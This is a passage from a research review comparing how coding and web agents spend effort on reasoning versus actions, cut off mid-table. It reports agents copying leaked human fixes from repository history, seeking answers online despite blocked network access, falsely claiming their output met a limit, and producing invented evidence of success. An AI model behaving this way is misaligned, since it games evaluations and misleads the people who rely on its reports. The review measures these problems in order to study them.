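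Even so, this is better evidence for the score than the regressions. All the candidates for a task come from the same model at the same effort, so differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain why the low-scoring run succeeded more often. Choosing randomly between two runs would have solved about 21% of tasks. The runs the judge chose solved 27.3%, a little over half of the possible gain.

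This shows that the score helps predict which run failed, but not that overthinking caused the failure, since a judge that merely noticed abandoned attempts would make the same choices. Cuadron and colleagues didn't compare their judge with an ordinary one that picks the patch that looks more likely to be correct, or with a rule that discards runs in which the agent never tested its patch. Without such a comparison, the selection result supports using a judge but not overthinking as the explanation for failure. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a later method for coding and other tasks, a model compares candidate trajectories in pairs, without reference to overthinking, and the operator submits the best one.

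### The effect of native function calling

Changing the interface had a larger effect than selection. With native function calling, a model issues actions in a structured format that the provider supports directly. Without it, the prompt describes a text format and the scaffold extracts commands from the model's output. When Cuadron and colleagues switched o1 at high effort from the text format to native function calling, its solve rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

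The model and its effort setting stayed the same, so much of what the judge had scored as overthinking depended on how o1 sent its commands. One plausible reason is that a model writing plain text can continue with the next command, whereas a native call returns control to the scaffold. The judge would then have mistaken a formatting problem for a preference for internal reasoning. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained o1 on multi-step tasks in the native format, so that it behaved better when using that format. It is hard to decide between these explanations because o1's reasoning is hidden.

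Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains the whole gain. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate benchmark, native function calling raised o1's score on multi-turn tasks only from 36% to 41%. This smaller gain is weak evidence of another cause, because those tasks may depend less on the interface than repairing a repository does.

The interface may also account for some of the difference between reasoning models and other models. Switching the interface lowered o1's score by 1.38 points, more than the 1.28 points that separate the two groups' averages. Only one of the nine plotted reasoning configurations used native function calling, while at least two of the six others did (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o).

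Current agents generally call their tools natively, and many send several independent calls in one message to save steps. Under the 2025 rules, a judge could give such a run a score of 8 or more. That score would be wrong for an agent that opens three files at once, because none of the three actions depends on the result of another. A new version of the score would have to penalize only dependent actions that are sent together.

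### Later studies of agent trajectories

No one seems to have repeated the study on newer coding agents. *ADORA* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, reuses the judge's instructions, but most later researchers measured behavior in other ways. Outside coding, *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) soon described the same tendency, with examples, as "ignoring facts".

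*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on the effect of thinking by comparing the same coordinating agent with and without explicit reasoning. In some cases, the agent did worse with reasoning. It worked through a calculation in text and reached a confident wrong answer without calling the code tool, which it used successfully when reasoning was off. It also wrongly decided that an online document was inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching. These cases show that reasoning can displace a necessary action, but they include only examples where thinking hurt, so they don't show how often this happens or whether it outweighs the benefits.

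Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (the step of the first edit had a correlation of 0.68 with success), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation (0.50). Agents that devoted more of their first ten steps to edits solved fewer (−0.78). These results agree with the advice to look before editing and to test before finishing. But the agents ranged from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so general ability may again explain both the habits and the results. One agent, built on ByteDance's Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

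*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that longer trajectories are often a sign of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same for each of their 19 agents, whose failed runs were between 14% and 112% longer than their successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the relation reversed, and successful runs averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Comparing one agent's runs across tasks makes length look harmful when it isn't, because difficult tasks take more steps and also cause more failures.

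The same study contains failures that more exploration of the code would probably not have prevented. Twelve tasks needed only a small patch to one file, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. The best agent found the correct file all twelve times. In ten of the tasks, it had the relevant code in its context but misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be, usually by treating a symptom in one component when the cause lay in another. Its patches passed its own tests.

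*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues define it. It studied seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each of 1,184 failed runs, and two people reviewed the whole trajectory and set the final labels. The two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), which makes these labels more trustworthy than the 2025 scores.

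The annotators looked for the decisive error behind each failure. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. In one run, the agent got an error message that the program "sudo", which grants administrator rights, was not found. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the required folder and built everything in the wrong place. Another 4.1% of decisive errors came from continuing despite contrary evidence, and 3.7% from acting before a basic check. Together, these three causes account for 38.5% of the failures, and all of them involve feedback that the agent didn't seek or didn't use. Missing knowledge accounted for another 24.0%, and closer attention to error messages would not necessarily have supplied it.

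The median decisive error came at step 7 of a 27-step run, but the first visible sign of trouble came only at about step 16. Such signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one of them while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. The annotators knew how each run ended, so hindsight may have widened this difference. The difference is still the best evidence that using feedback matters more than receiving it. The 2025 score largely misses this distinction when it gives a repeated failed fix a 0.

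Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the length of the reasoning before these errors, so the results don't show that long thought caused them. An agent can adopt a false assumption in a single line. They also found that only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after the failure was beyond repair, while the rest continued with misdirected repairs, useless checks, repetition or invented evidence of success.

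In more recent agents, premature disengagement has partly given way to stopping too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that agents kept working long after their first correct patch, and that their further edits sometimes broke it. More testing doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of twenty successive requests on the same code. The agents ran tests before finishing, but they tested what they had written instead of what the user had asked for, so the tests shared their assumptions. Among the chains that ran to the end, the models passed the last request's own tests in 84% to 94%, but 29% to 55% ended with a failing test from an earlier request or from the original repository.

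## More steps or more thought per step at equal token budgets

Trajectory studies such as Mehtiyev and Assunção's compare agents that differ in many ways, so they can't show what a single agent would gain from a larger budget for thought or for action. Shen and colleagues published a controlled comparison in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. They ran one model on one set of tasks and spent extra tokens in three ways. Extra steps helped most, but only by a few tasks.

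### Three ways to spend tokens on WebArena

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a map. Shen and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model that Google released in March 2025, on 62 randomly selected tasks. At each step the model received a screenshot of the current page and a text list of its elements. It could then click, type, scroll, go back, search the web or finish with an answer. It could take up to 30 steps per task, although most tasks need only about six. The scaffold kept only the three most recent observations in context, so late steps used only slightly more tokens than early ones.

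Without any reasoning, the agent solved 14.76% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. With brief reasoning before each action, it solved 23.81%. A longer prompt, which also asked for a checklist, a check of earlier inputs and a comparison of possible actions, gave 23.33%. Shen and colleagues therefore took brief reasoning as their baseline and added to it in three ways:

- Re-checking: when the agent tries to finish, a prompt tells it to pause, check the page and think again. The agent can confirm its answer or continue the task. The scaffold can repeat this several times.
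- Forced thinking: at every step, the scaffold adds a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper" after the model's reasoning, so that the model reasons further before it acts. The experiment used one to four such phrases per step.
- Best-of-n: at every step, the scaffold samples three, five or seven candidate actions and takes the most common one. This is a vote on single actions, unlike the selection among complete attempts that Cuadron and colleagues tested.

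The success rate reached at least 28% with repeated re-checking and leveled off near 26% with forced thinking. Best-of-n improved it the least, even though it used the most tokens.

The agent's behavior fits this ranking. After one re-check, it changed its decision about a quarter of the time. In one case, it had found the right address in an address book and declared the task finished. On the re-check, it noticed that the task was to change the address and opened the edit form. Forced thinking changed the action only 15% of the time, and most of those changes reordered the same subtasks. Shen and colleagues use the information argument to explain the difference.

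### How much the web comparison supports

Each of the 62 tasks is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the rise from 23.81% to 28% amounts to fewer than three tasks. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of luck within each task, but another random selection of tasks could still change the ranking. The differences are even smaller in the appendix results, where the scaffold applied each method only once.

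| Method, applied once | Success rate | Gain over brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning only | 23.81% | – |
| Re-checking | 26.14% | 2.33 |
| Forced thinking | 24.81% | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 25.03% | 1.22 |
| Re-checking and forced thinking | 26.33% | 2.52 |
| Re-checking and best-of-n | 27.36% | 3.55 |

The scores for re-checking, forced thinking and best-of-n differ by less than one task, with best-of-n slightly ahead of forced thinking. Combining re-checking with best-of-n gained 3.55 points, exactly the sum of their separate gains. Combining it with forced thinking gained 2.52 points, less than the sum of 3.33. Shen and colleagues write that combining the methods did not produce additive gains, but this is true only of the second combination. The differences are too small to show whether the methods complement each other.

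Re-checking also combines thinking with acting, since the prompt explicitly asks the agent to think again, and the agent kept to its decision about three quarters of the time. Re-checking happens when the agent is about to finish, and a second look is worth most then because the agent may be stopping too early. Forced thinking spreads its tokens over every step, including the easy ones. The study has no control that forces extra thinking only before the final answer without letting the agent act again, so some of the advantage may come from when the agent spent the tokens rather than what it spent them on.

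Extra rounds can help even without an environment. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise its own solutions to olympiad problems over several rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds, up to a limit. Revision alone, without new observations, could therefore explain part of the gain on WebArena.

Repeated re-checking lowered success on some tasks, including map tasks, and Shen and colleagues saw the agent replace correct answers with wrong ones. Overall success also fell at the largest budgets.

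The largest gain in the experiment came from brief reasoning, which added nine points to an agent that had only acted, about twice what re-checking added afterward. This suggests that the first few reasoning tokens help far more than later ones. The comparison between more steps and more thought per step therefore applies to an agent that already reasons a little. How quickly the benefit of extra reasoning declines probably depends on the model. Gemma 3 is not a reasoning model like o1, and inserting "wait" into its output is a crude substitute for training it to reason at length.

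### Making newer agents continue

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) later applied the same kind of prompt to stronger models in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, using search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks from existing benchmarks. Whenever an agent tried to stop, the scaffold prompted it to continue, until its context reached a set length. They tested five models, with a fresh run for each length.

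As the token budget grew, most agents improved at first and then leveled off or got worse, while some fluctuated or declined from the beginning. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B made statistically significant gains up to a context of 112,000 tokens but not from there to 128,000. The researchers ran each of the 189 tasks only once per length, so they could have missed a small further gain. Many tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to long histories that interfere with the agent's reasoning and partly to chance, since they started a new run for each budget.

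The design also puts long runs at a disadvantage, because an agent that has already found the right answer must continue and can only lose it. But even when agents summarized their progress before each new step or got feedback from GPT-5 as a reviewer, their scores were higher but still leveled off or fell. Sampling four whole trajectories in parallel instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct trajectory by about half, though the models often failed to pick the correct one.

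### Revising code after real test results

In these experiments, an extra step often returned little information that could expose a mistake, but Li and Shi tested a case where it returned a great deal. They compared four strategies under the same token limits, using Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) on 15 hard coding tasks, each with a set of tests for unusual inputs.

In the reasoning-only strategy, the model thinks at length and submits one program. In best-of-n, the model writes several programs, then a perfect selector runs the benchmark's own tests on them and keeps one that passes, if any does. The other two strategies return the test results to the model so it can revise its program. One uses a single agent for everything, while the other splits the work between a writer and a reviewer. The same model plays both roles, and the reviewer turns each test failure into a list of defects.

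| Token limit per task | Reasoning only | Best-of-n with perfect selector | Single agent with test results | Writer and reviewer with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

At the smallest limit, 1,000 tokens, best-of-n was clearly ahead, probably because there was little room for revision. By 5,000 tokens, revision had overtaken it. The final gap between 86.7% and 100% is only two tasks out of 15, but it was the same in all three repetitions. Bad selection can't explain the gap, so this is a stronger comparison with sampling than the one on WebArena.

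The comparison with reasoning is weaker because Li and Shi ran the reasoning-only strategy only once, and its 73.3% score depended on how they split the tokens between thinking and writing. In a separate run with a larger share for thinking, it solved 86.7% of the tasks, against 93.3% for the writer and reviewer. That is a difference of one task, although the reasoning run used 57% more tokens.

The token limits in the table are maximums, and not every strategy used its full budget. When test results are available, the process ends as soon as the program passes. At the 20,000-token limit, the writer and reviewer generated an average of 1,029 tokens per task, compared with 1,431 for the single agent. A test result can save tokens by showing that no more work is necessary, which reasoning alone can't establish for certain.

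The same tests guided the revisions and determined the final score. After a failure, the model saw the test's input, expected result and actual result, and then had to pass that test. The perfect selector also used these tests, so the comparison with best-of-n is fair in this respect, but the reasoning-only model never saw them. Li and Shi also tried 32 tasks that were new to the method, where revision raised the pass rate from 90.6% to 100%, but the tests were again used for both feedback and scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the agent doesn't see the tests used to score its patch. The model reached 100% with nearly complete feedback, so an agent that has to write its own tests will probably do less well.

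The writer and reviewer setup also helped models other than Claude, raising GPT-5's score from 80.0% to 100% and Qwen3-235B's from 71.1% to 93.3%. Even with feedback, the writer still needed a substantial share of the tokens. When Li and Shi divided 10,000 tokens in different ways, the system solved 93.3% of the tasks if the writer got at least half the tokens but only 6.7% if it got a tenth, presumably because the writer often ran out of tokens before finishing a program.

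### Feedback that can detect the fault

Li and Shi call feedback grounded when an instrument produces it by observing the program or document, for example by running the code or measuring a page's layout. A model's opinion of its own work is ungrounded. Grounding isn't enough, because the instrument must also be able to detect the kind of fault present, a requirement they call coverage. A linter's feedback is grounded because the linter reads the source code, but it doesn't cover errors that appear only when the program runs, because the linter doesn't run it.

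To test this, they kept the coding tasks and the model fixed and changed what the reviewer received.

| Reviewer receives | Solved before review | Solved after review | Average versions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.07 |
| Code and linter output | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.07 |
| Code and test results | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1.53 |

The linter did no better than rereading the code, as the coverage principle predicts for bugs that appear only at run time. But test results led by only one task in a single run, and rereading also recovered three tasks. The difference in tokens is more convincing, since the agent used about 2,600 tokens per task with test results and about 7,100 with either the linter or rereading. The paper describes one review per run, which would allow at most two versions, but the average was 2.07 versions, so some runs must have had more.

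The result was clearer for slides, where a program that reads the exact position of every element can detect text that overlaps or runs off the slide. When the reviewer received the program's measurements, the average number of layout defects per task fell from 1.25 to 0.33. When a vision-language model reviewed screenshots instead, the number rose. It couldn't see faults that were cropped out of the screenshots, and the changes it requested often broke the alignment of other elements.

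The same failure to notice defects affects scoring. On a separate set of 15 dense scientific figures, a model judging screenshots rated 14 perfect, while the measuring program found defects in 12. Using the screenshot judge as an experiment's metric would have left almost no room to measure improvement.

Here too, the program that guided the revisions also scored them, and the scaffold kept the best-scoring version, so some improvement was guaranteed. Li and Shi argue that the gain isn't circular because the screenshot reviewer failed under the same metric. That failure shows that another round of revision is not enough to lower the count, but not that people would prefer the revised slides. They leave a study of human preferences to future work.

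They also report two kinds of task where feedback made no clear difference. In video editing, the first attempt was already good and the gain was not statistically significant, although a harder set of edits left room for a real gain. In research reports, the first draft was already 98% accurate on the facts they checked. The model had probably learned these well-known facts in training, so it had little to gain from looking them up. With so little room for improvement, the test can't show whether feedback would help with obscure facts.

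### Raising the limit on steps

Unlike telling an agent to continue, raising its horizon still lets it finish early, and helps only the runs that would otherwise have ended too soon. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and varied its horizon from 25 to 150 steps. Its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose substantially, reaching 61.4% at 150 steps, but the gains were small after about 125.

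Much of the early rise probably comes from giving the agent enough steps to finish. In the trajectories that Song and colleagues collected for training, most successful runs took between 20 and 60 steps, so a limit of 25 would have cut many of them short. The plateau is harder to interpret because the context stayed fixed at 128,000 tokens, which may have ended some runs before they reached the step limit. The training examples also excluded runs of more than 100 steps, and the later reinforcement learning limited runs to 150. An agent with more context and training on longer tasks might level off later.

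Beyond the plateau, parallel attempts helped more. The solve rate rose to 70.8% with eight attempts per task and a model that chose among them by predicting their test results. A perfect choice among the eight would have given 76.2%. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trained another family of software agents, compared additional steps with additional attempts at equal waiting time. More steps worked better up to roughly 100 to 140 steps, and more attempts worked better after that. Comparing at equal waiting time favors parallel attempts, because a server can run them at the same time but the operator still pays for the tokens of each one.

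*Timely Machine* (2026) points out that token counts leave out the time tools take, which means that comparisons at equal token budgets can mislead in the other direction. The WebArena comparison and Li and Shi's coding experiment both matched tokens, so neither shows which strategy is fastest.

The point at which extra steps stop helping varies widely with the task. In *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), GLM-4.5 stopped improving on search tasks after about eight tool calls, and more calls sometimes lowered accuracy by adding redundant information. *Gym-Anything* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on long tasks in ordinary computer programs. The model completed 2.0% of them with an average of about 50 steps, 6.5% with about 200 and 11.5% with about 1,300. Many of these tasks probably can't be completed in under 100 steps, however well the agent thinks.

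A better agent may also need fewer steps. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) compares two research agents of the same size and reports that the newer one performed 16.7% better on average across five benchmarks while taking 43% fewer steps. The agents were trained differently, so the result doesn't show that taking fewer steps helps, only that step count is a poor measure of how much useful information an agent has gathered.

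### Scores over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) has the longest runs. It contains 134 tasks in areas such as software, science, optimization and formal mathematics, and five models each attempted every task in three 12-hour runs. An agent could test its work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which scored it against hidden criteria and returned feedback. The table gives the average best score so far, out of 100, for three of the models.

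| Time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 23.3 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 27.1 |
| 6 hours | 48.1 | 44.5 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 29.9 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 47.6 | 30.9 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 31.0 |

All three continued to improve, but more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and 0.4 in the last two. ByteDance Seed fitted these averages with a log-sigmoid curve,

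S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S(t) is the score after time t, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steep it is. Rearranging gives S / (S_max − S) = (t / t_mid)^β. Each doubling of the time therefore multiplies the ratio of points gained to points still attainable by the same factor, 2^β.

The curve fits each model's 12-hour average with an R² of at least 0.997, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining hours to within about one point. These results are useful for deciding whether to let a group of agents continue, but they are weak evidence for this particular formula. The average of many best-so-far scores is bound to rise smoothly, and three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. Scores on single tasks are much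 less smooth than the average, with long plateaus, sudden jumps and sometimes setbacks.

The horizontal axis is total time, including reasoning, actions and waiting for tools, so the curves can't show how an agent should divide its effort between reasoning and acting. A best-so-far score also ignores any damage the agent does later, whereas the agents that Li and colleagues forced to continue were scored on their final answers. The same judge scored the agents and gave them feedback, so the results have the same limitation as Li and Shi's coding tests.

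One experiment separates the benefit of accumulated experience from the benefit of having several chances. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, with only the best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts scored 36.1. The continuous agent kept its code and notes as well as the judge's feedback, so part of its 6.9-point advantage comes from not having to repeat earlier work.

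This appears to conflict with the results for software agents, where new attempts eventually beat more steps. The difference is probably due to feedback. An *EdgeBench* agent receives a score for each submission and can earn partial credit, so a later step often has a specific result to improve on. In one 12-hour run on gravitational-wave data, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions. Only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but that score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0. A software agent on SWE-bench Verified is not told whether its patch passes the hidden tests. Once it has run the checks it can think of, further steps may reveal little about what is still wrong, while a new attempt may avoid the original mistake.

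## What the reasoning-effort setting changes in an agent's behaviour

The experiments on web and coding tasks varied thought and action separately. Most users of commercial models can't do that, because they get a single effort setting that changes both. Sun and colleagues measured the effects of this setting by running eight models from 2026 at several effort levels with the same tasks, prompts and scaffolds. Two of their benchmarks require an agent: Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, from which they took 44 software tasks. The other two contain mathematics and science questions that a model answers in a single call.

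### More thought and more steps

To compare resource use fairly, Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks that a model solved at every reasoning-effort level. The table shows the averages for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, on those tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Each call issues one command, so one call corresponds to one step.

| Per task | Low effort | Highest effort tested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 | 1.9 |
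| Cost of input | $0.17 | $0.60 | 3.5 |
| Cost of generated text, including reasoning | $0.10 | $0.64 | 6.4 |
| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 | 4.5 |

The agent made almost twice as many calls and, judging by output cost, generated roughly three times as much text per call. Input cost rose by nearly the square of the increase in calls, as expected when each call processes the history again. Input accounts for about 44% of the added cost, so a user who pays for more reasoning also pays for a longer trajectory.

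The same pattern appears on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per task at each effort level. For all five models that Sun and colleagues examined, the average cost of tasks solved at every level rose with each increase in effort. Input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost, and reasoning tokens made up at most 15% where the records included them.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found similar increases in a preregistered experiment on hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Compared with low effort, the "xhigh" level added 12,000 to 16,000 reasoning tokens and 23 to 30 steps per task, and cost 2.4 to 4.5 times as much. All six timeouts and four empty patches occurred at the two highest levels. Even at low effort, the number of steps varied with the task. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 34.8 steps on these tasks and 6.0 on a set of much simpler ones.

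The number of steps doesn't always rise with effort, either. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built the core of a drafting program in 65 steps at low effort, 46 at high and 121 at maximum. It got full marks each time.

### Turning reasoning off

Turning reasoning off can also lengthen a trajectory. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that it solved in 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much. With the extra calls, its input cost rose twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, which outweighed the savings on reasoning. Sun and colleagues don't name the benchmark for this result, but it must be one of the two that allow more than one call.

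As with Gemma 4, an agent that doesn't think may have to find out by trial what it could have worked out with a little reasoning, while one that thinks a great deal finds more things to check and look up. The number of steps may therefore be lowest at some moderate amount of reasoning, although the figures for the two extremes come from different models.

A low effort setting also changes more than the length of the reasoning. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 42.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off, 31.5% at low effort and 37.1% at maximum effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 63.6% with reasoning off and only 18.2% at low effort. If low effort only shortened the reasoning, its scores should fall between those for no reasoning and those for more reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to save tokens at low effort also stops acting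 too soon.

### How developers train the setting

Developers implement effort settings in different ways and disclose their methods only in part. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context sizes, then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Inkling's reinforcement learning gives the model a numerical effort value and penalizes it for each token. Kimi K3's training penalizes a trajectory that exceeds a token budget for its problem, which covers the text of tool calls as well as reasoning.

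*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains the penalty approach in more detail. The user chooses an effort value b, and training subtracts an amount from the reward that depends on the number of reasoning tokens. The charge per token is k₀ at the lowest effort b_min and decays exponentially as effort rises, which gives a formula of the form

k(b) = k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

where τ controls how quickly the charge falls. There is no hard limit on tokens. The model does best if it stops reasoning when one more token would raise its chance of success by less than the charge. Suppose that the chance of success after ℓ tokens is p_max − A·e^(−ℓ/λ), so that it approaches a maximum with diminishing returns. Setting the gain from one more token, (A/λ)·e^(−ℓ/λ), equal to k(b) gives the best length:

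ℓ* = λ · ln(A / (λk₀)) + (λ/τ)(b − b_min)

The preferred length rises linearly with the effort value, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* predicts. The slope depends on λ, which is larger for tasks where further thought remains useful for longer. If τ is 25, raising the effort value by 25 adds 4,000 tokens when λ is 4,000 tokens, but only 400 when λ is 400.

This assumes that the model can estimate how much a task would benefit from reasoning. Sun and colleagues found little sign of that. They concluded that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation, because agents used much more computation at high effort even on tasks they had solved with little at low effort.

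Training can also make the effort setting an actual limit. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort value sets the budget for a rollout, and a rollout that exhausts its budget gets no reward for correctness. A further penalty favors the shorter of two equally correct solutions. After this training, the model needed fewer tokens for comparable results on DeepSWE and continued to benefit from extra effort over a wider range of levels. How much an agent gains from high effort therefore depends partly on whether its developer trained it to use a large budget.

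The effect of a penalty also depends on which tokens it counts. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent with a single fixed penalty instead of a user setting. The penalty counts everything the agent generates, including tool calls, but not observations. If a 20-token command prints a 10,000-token log, the penalty counts only the 20 tokens, while the user pays for the whole log. This gives the agent little incentive to limit how much it reads, which may be one reason input accounts for most of the cost of long tasks.

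*CARE-PO* (2026) instead measures actions, dividing the number of tool calls by an estimate of how many the task needs. One extra call adds 1/3 to this ratio if the estimate is three and 1/10 if it is ten. The effort tier determines how strongly training penalizes excess calls and rewards using fewer. A "low" setting is meant to reduce the number of steps here and the amount of reasoning in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, so results for one model's setting may not apply to another's.

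### Different strategies at higher effort

At higher effort, an agent spends some of its extra steps on a different kind of work. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a repository's history can contain the human fix, so an agent can look up the answer. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level tested. On one task, the agent at highest effort first made the same repair it had made with reasoning off. It then found the human fix in the history, overwrote its own file with that version, ran the tests that came with the fix and confirmed that the two files matched. Both runs passed, but the one at highest effort took 27 calls and cost $1.00, while the one with reasoning off took 15 calls and cost $0.19.

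Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most network access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at the highest effort setting, compared with 9.1% at low effort. The solve rates at these two settings show how much of the apparent benefit of higher effort had depended on the leak.

| Model | Original tasks, low to highest effort | Corrected tasks, low to highest effort |
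|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (from high, its lowest level) | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

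All eight models gained less from higher effort on the corrected tasks, and the average gain fell from about 26 percentage points to 8. Each figure comes from one run of 44 tasks, so the results for single models are uncertain. The scoring also counts a correct solution as a failure if it cost more than $5, which puts high effort at a disadvantage. Still, the consistent drop is a good reason to distrust effort comparisons on benchmarks where agents can find the answers.

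The leak also affects the step counts for GPT-5.6-sol, which come from the original tasks, so some of its additional calls went into finding and copying the fix. But the leak can't explain the whole rise in cost, because on corrected tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level still cost 1.8 to 26 times as much as the lowest.

Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the actions in a sample of trajectories. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models verified more at the highest effort level, both on tasks they passed at the lowest and highest levels and on tasks they failed at both, so the additional checks often left the outcome unchanged. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's checker found that it did not. The low-effort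 run passed.

On open-ended work, higher effort can make an agent more ambitious. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asks agents to improve the procedure for training a model. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% at the lowest effort level to 64% at the highest. At low effort, the agents mostly adjusted budgets, logging and optimization settings. The paper attributes the benefit of effort to agents attempting the changes that matter, not to better execution of each attempt.

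### Successes that disappear at higher effort

An agent can solve more tasks overall at a higher effort level and still fail some that it solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, this happened with all eight models between their lowest and highest levels. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

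Sun and colleagues caution that they ran each agent task only once per level, so some of these reversals are noise. Chance could easily explain the decline for GPT-5.6-sol. If each of the 13 tasks that changed were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

The four runs per task on DeepSWE allow a stricter test, in which a task counts as lost only if all four runs at the higher level fail. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. Even so, a user who gets only one run has no guarantee that a higher level will succeed where a lower one did.

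### Starting low and retrying high

If a user can tell whether an attempt succeeded, it makes sense to use high effort only after a failure. In what Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering, the agent first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, it starts from scratch at the highest level.

Laddering costs less than always using the highest level when

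c_low < s · c_top

Here c_low is the average cost of a low-effort attempt over all tasks, s is the share of tasks that low effort solves, and c_top is what top effort would have cost on average on those tasks. If low effort solves 60% of tasks and top effort would have cost $1 on each of them, low-effort attempts must average less than 60 cents.

On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% with top effort alone to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. It raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. All eight models solved more tasks with laddering, but four cost 8% to 88% more. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, seven of the eight cost less, with a median saving of 15.5%.

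Sun and colleagues calculated these results from existing runs. They counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the top-effort run solved it, so laddering could not do worse than top effort alone. The informative results are therefore the size of the improvement, the cost, and a comparison on DeepSWE that gives every strategy a second attempt after a failure.

| First attempt, then retry | GPT-5.6-sol: success | Cost per task | Claude Sonnet 5: success | Cost per task |
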